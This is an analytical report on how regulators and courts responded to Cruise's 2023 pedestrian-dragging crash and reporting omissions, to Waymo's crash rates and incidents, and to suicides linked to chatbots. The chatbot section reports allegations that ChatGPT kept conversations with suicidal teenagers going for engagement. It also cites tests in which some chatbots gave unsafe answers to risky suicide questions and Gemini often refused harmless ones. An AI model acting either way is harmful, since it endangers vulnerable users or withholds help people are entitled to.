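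The dragging is easier to judge, because Exponent concluded that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. After an impact, Cruise's software used the object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had hit it. Just before the collision, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others.

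Cruise counted this as the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles, but the fault that caused the dragging affected the whole fleet. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". A month later, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car still.

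### What Cruise left out

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, its biggest spike for any incident. According to Quinn Emanuel, executives became fixated on correcting the story. They showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and staff told them the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Senior executives knew about the dragging by about 6:30 the next morning, but staff kept repeating the false statement into the afternoon.

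Cruise's plan for officials was to play a 45-second video that showed the whole accident, then answer questions. Staff did not intend to bring up the dragging themselves. The plan worked with San Francisco's transportation, police and fire agencies, whose officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. It failed with the three agencies that regulated Cruise:

- **NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency.** The video kept freezing, and nobody described the part that officials had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its written reports until November 3.
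- **The DMV.** Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, though with glitches. DMV officials maintained that it ended when the car first stopped, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Cruise uploaded the full video for the DMV on October 13.
- **The CPUC.** A Cruise employee briefed an analyst by phone. In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), the analyst recalled hearing that the car had stopped immediately and receiving no offer of a video. The employee recalled making that offer. The CPUC received the full video on October 19.

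Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But Cruise was paying the firm, which interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and no regulators. Some of those employees described a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, so it probably did not plan to hide the dragging altogether. It seems to have been willing to let officials discover the dragging but reluctant to point it out.

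### What regulators punished

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | DMV | Suspension of permits for driverless testing and service, with no set end | Unsafe cars and withheld information |
| June 20, 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty and additional collision reports | Withheld information |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
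| November 14, 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False report |

All three fines were for what Cruise told regulators or left out. The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500, the legal maximum, for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. Prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the agreement, which also requires a safety compliance program and annual reports (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The omission was easier to punish than the driving because NHTSA explicitly asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form, but no federal standard specified what a driverless car should do after hitting someone.

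The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits over both the crash and the company's conduct afterward. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. To get its permits back, it had to explain the technical cause, prove that it had fixed the problem, and explain why it had not shared complete data at first.

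The DMV would likely have restricted Cruise in some way even if the company had described the dragging on October 3, but the omission made an immediate and complete halt more likely. The first collision alone would probably not have led to a suspension, since the DMV left the permits in place while it thought the car had simply hit someone thrown into its path. The dragging might have been enough, since in August the DMV had restricted Cruise over crashes that did much less harm, with no dispute about honesty. But there are signs that the lack of candor made the response harsher. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A week later, a consultant told Cruise that, according to the governor's office, the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video.

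The DMV reasonably treated the omission as a safety problem. Regulators depend on companies for most of their information about crashes, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one casts doubt on its other reports. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement behind the $1.5 million penalty, records that Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and had to add details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

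Cruise halted driverless service in every city within days of the suspension, and Vogt resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Because of the crash, Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service while Waymo kept growing. But the business was losing a great deal of money before the crash, and General Motors might have withdrawn anyway.

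### Federal crash reports and the missing miles

Cruise broke a reporting rule called the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. Until then, NHTSA had often learned of crashes involving automated driving from the news, and companies differed in what they told it. The agency wanted prompt and consistent notice so that it could investigate possible defects. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. A company has to report a driverless car's crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused injury or property damage.

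In 2023 the order required companies to report specified crashes within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again whenever they learned something important. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to first report serious crashes and exempting many minor ones with less than $1,000 of damage. A longer deadline may make first reports more accurate, but it would not have solved the problem at Cruise. The company had left the drafting of its first report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew before it was filed.

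The order's main weakness is that it does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA's settlement filled this gap only for Cruise, which had to report its mileage in each zip code. The order also excludes near misses and cars that block a fire engine without hitting anything, so most of San Francisco's complaints would not have appeared in the federal data.

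### California's new rules

California finished rewriting its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, about two and a half years after the crash. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes them. Companies must report miles traveled, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate, without suspending its permit. The rules also loosened one restriction by allowing driverless heavy trucks.

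The final rules require a safety case covering the car's hardware, software and operations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies submit only a "comprehensive description" of it. They must explain how their evidence supports the argument, but they don't have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV thought could be too technical and voluminous. The DMV does not prescribe a safety standard, because it found that no single standard exists for automated driving. It can ask for more information about incidents on public roads.

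The quality of a company's safety case matters because the testing requirement is modest. Before carrying the public, a company must drive ordinary-sized cars 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Cruise had driven at least 50 times that total before one of its cars injured a pedestrian, so a new company could easily complete the tests without encountering a situation like the one at Market Street. A good safety case would have to address what the car does after a collision, even if the company had never seen one. The DMV will need staff who can tell from a description when a safety case leaves this out.

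Much of the 2026 rewrite resembles what San Francisco asked for before the crash. In early 2023 the city wanted reports on unplanned stops, evidence that cars were ready before a service expanded, and limits on fleet growth. The new rules require the reports and the evidence, and let the DMV impose the limits. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events. But the crash was not the only influence. A 2024 state law required companies to respond to emergency officials' messages, and Waymo's cars were still causing problems for emergency crews in 2026. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi services did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

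## Waymo's incidents and safety record, 2025–2026

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company since Cruise closed, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In 2025 and 2026, however, its cars drove past stopped school buses, blocked emergency crews and entered closed freeway lanes. Most of these incidents involved no collision and so do not appear in its crash rates, but regulators had good reason to act on several of them.

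### Crash rates

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, using the crash reports it must file with NHTSA.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
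| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges in the last column reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash count and assume the human rates are exact. The range for serious injuries is widest because the figures imply that Waymo had only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weighted these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Both the human and Waymo rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

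The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars in a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

Waymo's count of serious crashes may be too low, because it lists a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page by a Texas injury lawyer, lists four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 alone that federal reports label as serious with hospitalization. Some of these may not meet the police definition of a serious injury, or may have happened in other cities. But even ten serious crashes would be more than 80 percent below the human figure.

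Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes to count, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The overall result is based on 64 crashes and the researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable driver would have reported.

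These findings do not apply to other robotaxi companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate the competitors' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but that method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to make one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock explained why this takes so many miles. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate *r* and drives *m* miles, the chance that it has no deaths is e^(−*rm*). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet with no deaths is safer than human drivers, that chance must be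 5 percent or less at the human rate. *rm* must therefore be at least about 3, which requires about 275 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than passing that test. The margin of error on a count of *n* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*n* of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, more than thirty times Waymo's total.

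Waymo has almost reached 275 million miles, but not without deaths. Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving its cars through August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** One person died in a collision of several vehicles. Initial reports did not blame the Waymo.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck the rider.
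- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo.

*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the company's and the police's account of the third crash. The Waymo detected the man from about 150 feet away and began to slow down in case he crossed its lane. It had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side, and it stopped immediately. Police said nobody was at fault.

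The first two fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is well inside that range, so the data are consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more deadly. The Dallas crash has since brought the total to three, so Waymo would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth to pass Kalra and Paddock's test.

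Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, but excluding them would bias the comparison, because the human rate also includes many drivers who were in fatal crashes they did not cause.

Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people than human drivers would, because the large fall in serious injuries would be hard to explain if the cars were deadlier. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined the company's 45 most serious crashes over a period ending in August 2025, and the finding in its title gives this some support. But the lower death rate is still inferred from injuries, and that inference could be wrong if the cars had a rare but unusually lethal defect.

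### The incidents that drew attention

In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular San Francisco cat. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) notes that the company had recorded 14 collisions with animals. Human drivers rarely report hitting a cat, so there is no human rate to compare with this number. The death would matter for human safety if it showed that the cars fail to detect something small and close to them, but we can't tell whether they do from the number of collisions.

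The school-bus incidents are much better evidence of a defect. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. But the following month its cars were still passing stopped buses in Austin, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports at least 19 illegal passes in Austin between the start of the school year and late January.

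NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on January 12. The Waymo stopped for the bus, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so this incident alone does not show that Waymo's cars drive worse than people. But the cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, so Waymo had not fixed the problem.

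On January 23 a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. She got out of a car in a line of traffic and ran into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo was going 17 mph and braked before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. The company put the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimated, using a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

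That model starts from the moment the girl appeared. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off might already have been going slower than 17 mph, though many would have been going faster, since the limit there was 25 mph. The same disagreement about where to start the comparison arose over Cruise's first collision. On these facts, the crash is weak evidence of a defect and some evidence that the brakes respond quickly.

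Waymo's cars have also obstructed traffic and emergency crews. In December 2025, many of them blocked San Francisco streets during a power outage, and the company suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Traffic jams on July 4, 2026, brought more complaints in the city. The Dallas Observer (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin on March 1. In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) describes body-camera video in which a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion.

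Waymo's most dangerous fault may be on freeways. By July 2026 it had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. By November the cars were back on California freeways and had trouble in construction zones again, on Highway 101. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo then recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company did not yet have a final fix.

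### Defects that an average crash rate hides

Passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance usually causes no crash, so it adds nothing to the rates in Waymo's table. A patient may be worse off because an ambulance arrived late, but nobody will record that as a robotaxi injury. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so the comparison also excludes freeway incidents, even a serious crash in a construction zone.

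An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. When the power goes out, each human driver decides separately how to cross a junction with dead traffic lights, and some do it badly. Waymo's cars share the same software and remote assistants, so one weakness can stop many of them at once. If a hundred cars stalled on the same evening, they could block fire engines from reaching part of a city, whereas the same number of stalls spread over a hundred days would be a nuisance.

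Waymo reduced injuries in intersection collisions by 96 percent, but in front-to-rear collisions by only 48 percent. Three of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved a passenger opening a door into someone's path, usually a cyclist's. Two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. The car was not driving badly in such cases, but Waymo can influence them through where it stops and how it warns passengers. Its cars already sound a chime when someone is approaching.

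Counting all reported incidents is a poor substitute for measuring crash rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided robotaxi incidents by autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, slightly below a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents included near misses and software faults and came from several places, while the miles came only from California. Regulators would learn more from rates for particular situations, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus or wrong entries per closed lane. Calculating those rates requires exposure data that nobody currently has to publish, though California's new rules require more reporting than federal rules do.

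Waymo's cars are still safer overall despite these defects. They had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, and none of the bus or emergency incidents described here caused injuries on that scale. The overall rate is a good reason to let the cars operate, but with restrictions on where they drive until the company fixes the repeated failures.

### Would a human have done better?

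Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that public acceptance of robotaxis will depend on how people judge each dramatic crash, rather than on crash rates. People will ask whether they would have avoided the crash themselves. Most consider themselves better than average drivers, and they give the company no credit for crashes that never happened. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. If Koopman is right, such announcements will do little to offset one crash that looks easy to avoid.

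Koopman's main example is Cruise's crash in San Francisco. The car made several mistakes, including speeding up toward a pedestrian still in the crosswalk, but Koopman expects people to find it hardest to forgive that the car dragged the pedestrian, because no reasonable human driver would have done so. Koopman sets aside Cruise's withholding of information, which may explain much of the anger.

The fatal Dallas crash began much like the one in San Francisco, with another vehicle throwing a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, but the Dallas robotaxi had already slowed down and it stopped after the impact. No regulator is known to have suspended Waymo over it, even though the man died and the woman in San Francisco survived. This is what Koopman would predict, but Waymo also released details of the crash promptly and the police blamed nobody, so the comparison doesn't show whether good driving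 or candor explains the regulators' response.

The public response to incidents involving emergency vehicles fits this explanation too, because almost everyone believes they would move aside for an ambulance. People's belief that they would stop for a school bus could likewise explain the anger about the school bus incidents. The five people who passed the bus in Austin show that this belief can be very wrong.

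Other cases fit the theory less well. Many human drivers would have hit the girl in Santa Monica, and by Waymo's calculation would have hit her harder, yet NHTSA opened an investigation within five days. Koopman could reply that people imagine they would have been driving more slowly. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any angry reaction could come from people overrating their own driving. The attention to KitKat seems to have more to do with how many people knew the cat than with whether a human driver would have avoided hitting it.

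Koopman also calls the claim that robotaxis already save lives factually unsupported. The figures on deaths still cannot prove it, though the evidence on serious injuries is now strong. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both may be right, since Koopman is predicting how people will judge robotaxis and Adkins is criticizing that judgment.

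### What governments did

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will need a license and an emergency-response plan, and that the state will oversee their fleets more closely. The incidents were only part of the cause, because the legislature had already passed a law in 2025, before the shooting in Austin and the explosion in Dallas, requiring driverless operators to get state authorization. The blocked ambulance probably did more to show why the plans mattered than to prompt the regulation.

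In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). The agency planned to meet the companies in the following weeks. The demand put pressure on them but was not a binding rule.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, came into office promoting Waymo's growth as good for the city, but on July 28 he backed a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin to control how autonomous vehicles behave, especially around emergency crews. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) links his support to the July 4 jams and the failures during power cuts. City transit and public safety officials also supported the bill. San Francisco had been raising the same problem since before Cruise's crash,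 so the incidents strengthened its case for a policy it already wanted.

California continued to let Waymo expand while restricting its most dangerous operations. In August the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed the company to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). In November the state ordered Waymo off freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The order was narrower than Cruise's suspension, and it suited the evidence, since the fault occurred in freeway construction zones and Waymo's safety record came from city streets.

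According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA plans broader rules that would define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and set tests to measure them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether a vehicle meets them, and he hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

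Such tests could catch a car that does not recognize a closed lane, but they would be less useful against some of the other failures. On January 12, a remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus, and a test of the car alone would not cover that assistant. A test of one car would also be unlikely to show what happens when hundreds request help during the same power cut. A safety case could cover the remote assistants and the whole fleet, but the regulator would then have to judge an argument instead of checking a test result.

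At the same time, NHTSA is loosening its standards for the vehicles themselves. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless cars, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, and it is considering dropping other requirements, such as mirrors. Morrison argues that a car no human will ever drive doesn't need them, and says the brakes would still have to perform as well as before. Dropping these requirements is consistent with stricter rules on how the cars behave. But as of July, NHTSA had yet to ask for public comment on the behavior rules, so cars without human controls could reach the roads in large numbers before any federal standard governs how they drive.

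## Chatbots and suicide

Researchers can compare how often robotaxis and human drivers crash per mile, but nobody has similar figures for chatbots and suicide. Lawmakers and courts have instead had to respond to individual deaths, and chatbot companies dispute that their products caused them.

*In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any time.*

### The deaths and the lawsuits

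Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She claimed that his extensive and intimate conversations with the chatbots led to his death (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

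In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of the court records, Moen (2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas the chatbots expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the claims, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on October 15.

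Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. As Fortune (2025) reports, the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

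OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, it argued that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. Metz quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as replying that ChatGPT had been used "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In February 2026 a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites a motion describing eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended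 the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

The families' chances depend partly on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. The Garcia ruling supports the families' position, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind the California judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. As of late October 2026, by Moen's count, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

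### What a count of deaths can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). The estimate gives a rough idea of how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure whether the conversations help or harm them.

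Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and nationality, so the true number among them could be quite different. But it would have to be thousands of times smaller for 33 lawsuits, some brought by people who survived, to be surprising.

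The small number of lawsuits is no evidence that ChatGPT is safe. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, about 720 more or fewer of them would die each year. The number of lawsuits might be about the same either way, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

To measure chatbots' effect on suicide, researchers would have to compare suicide rates among users and otherwise similar people who do not use chatbots. This is difficult because some people turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress, which would make users look worse off even if the chatbot did no harm. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, faced a similar problem in a four-week experiment that measured loneliness. They randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation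 but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. People who used it more ended up lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

OpenAI could get better evidence by giving a safer version of ChatGPT to a random group of users first. But suicide is so rare that a study would need nearly 20 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent difference in deaths. OpenAI has enough users, but it would have to match their accounts to death records, which would raise serious privacy problems. A study of suicide attempts would need fewer people, though attempts are harder to record reliably.

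A court can still read one person's conversations and decide whether they contributed to that person's death, whatever the average effect on other users. Conversations can also reveal a fault that affects many people, much as the Tempe crash exposed a flaw in every Uber car. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had failed to block some content because its software underestimated how serious the content was. It was also working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. Those admissions justified fixing ChatGPT at once, though they do not establish that the faults caused any of the deaths.

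### How chatbots answer people at risk

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND (2025) tested three chatbots on 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians first rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total. ChatGPT and Claude reliably answered the questions rated very low risk and never directly answered those rated very high risk. They were much less consistent on the questions in between. For questions rated high risk, one level below very high, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent. Gemini also often declined to answer harmless questions.

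Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbots, including many sold for mental health, with messages that simulated a user at increasing risk of suicide. By criteria that included giving emergency contact details, none of the responses was fully adequate, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate. Some of these failures were omissions that a developer could easily correct, so the result does not mean that half the chatbots encouraged self-harm.

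OpenAI updated ChatGPT that October with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the share of suicide-related responses that followed its rules rose from 77 to 91 percent. Independent clinicians reviewed difficult test cases and found 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, an older model, had given, according to Denver 7. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, ChatGPT probably fails less often in ordinary use. But if even 1 percent of the 1.2 million people a week received a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people each week.

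The two outside studies used isolated questions or short scripted exchanges, but Setzer and Raine talked to chatbots for months. A chatbot could do well in both studies and still respond badly after weeks of conversation with someone who had come to depend on it. OpenAI has reported more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations, but it designed and ran that test itself.

### How companies and governments responded

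Companies made the first changes. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). By the end of September it had added parental controls, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in distress. Character.AI went further in November and barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

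In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Five days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and limit their chatbots' effects on children. The orders did not require the companies to change anything.

New York passed the first binding rules in May 2025, less than seven months after Garcia sued. Its law requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

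California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, seven weeks after his parents sued. The law has applied since January 2026 and imposes several duties:

- Companies must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also publish the protocol.
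- They must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

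Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. He was probably right, because no company can show that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, and OpenAI's improved model still broke its rules in 9 percent of the difficult test cases. A ban would have prevented some harmful conversations, but also any helpful ones, and nobody knows which are more common.

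Support for regulation has come from both parties. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. When President Trump told officials that December to draft a federal law overriding many state AI rules, he exempted rules on child safety. In 2026, Washington State passed a companion-chatbot law that restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged.

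Other states have used existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for young users, which since August have included a separate set of features called ChatGPT for Teens.

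The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Regulators similarly found it easier to fine Cruise for what it left out of its reports than for how its car drove.

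### Whether the rules match the alleged failures

Lawmakers could pass SB 243 without knowing how to make a chatbot safe. Its protocol requirement leaves the technical choices to the company, and private lawsuits let the state enforce the law without building a specialist agency. Rules for minors are easier to defend politically than limits on what adults may discuss with a chatbot. Requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI costs little and is less likely than a ban to violate the right to free speech.

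Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines is probably the weakest remedy for what the families allege, because a person can know this and still become attached to one. When Setzer used Character.AI, it was already telling users that everything its characters said was made up.

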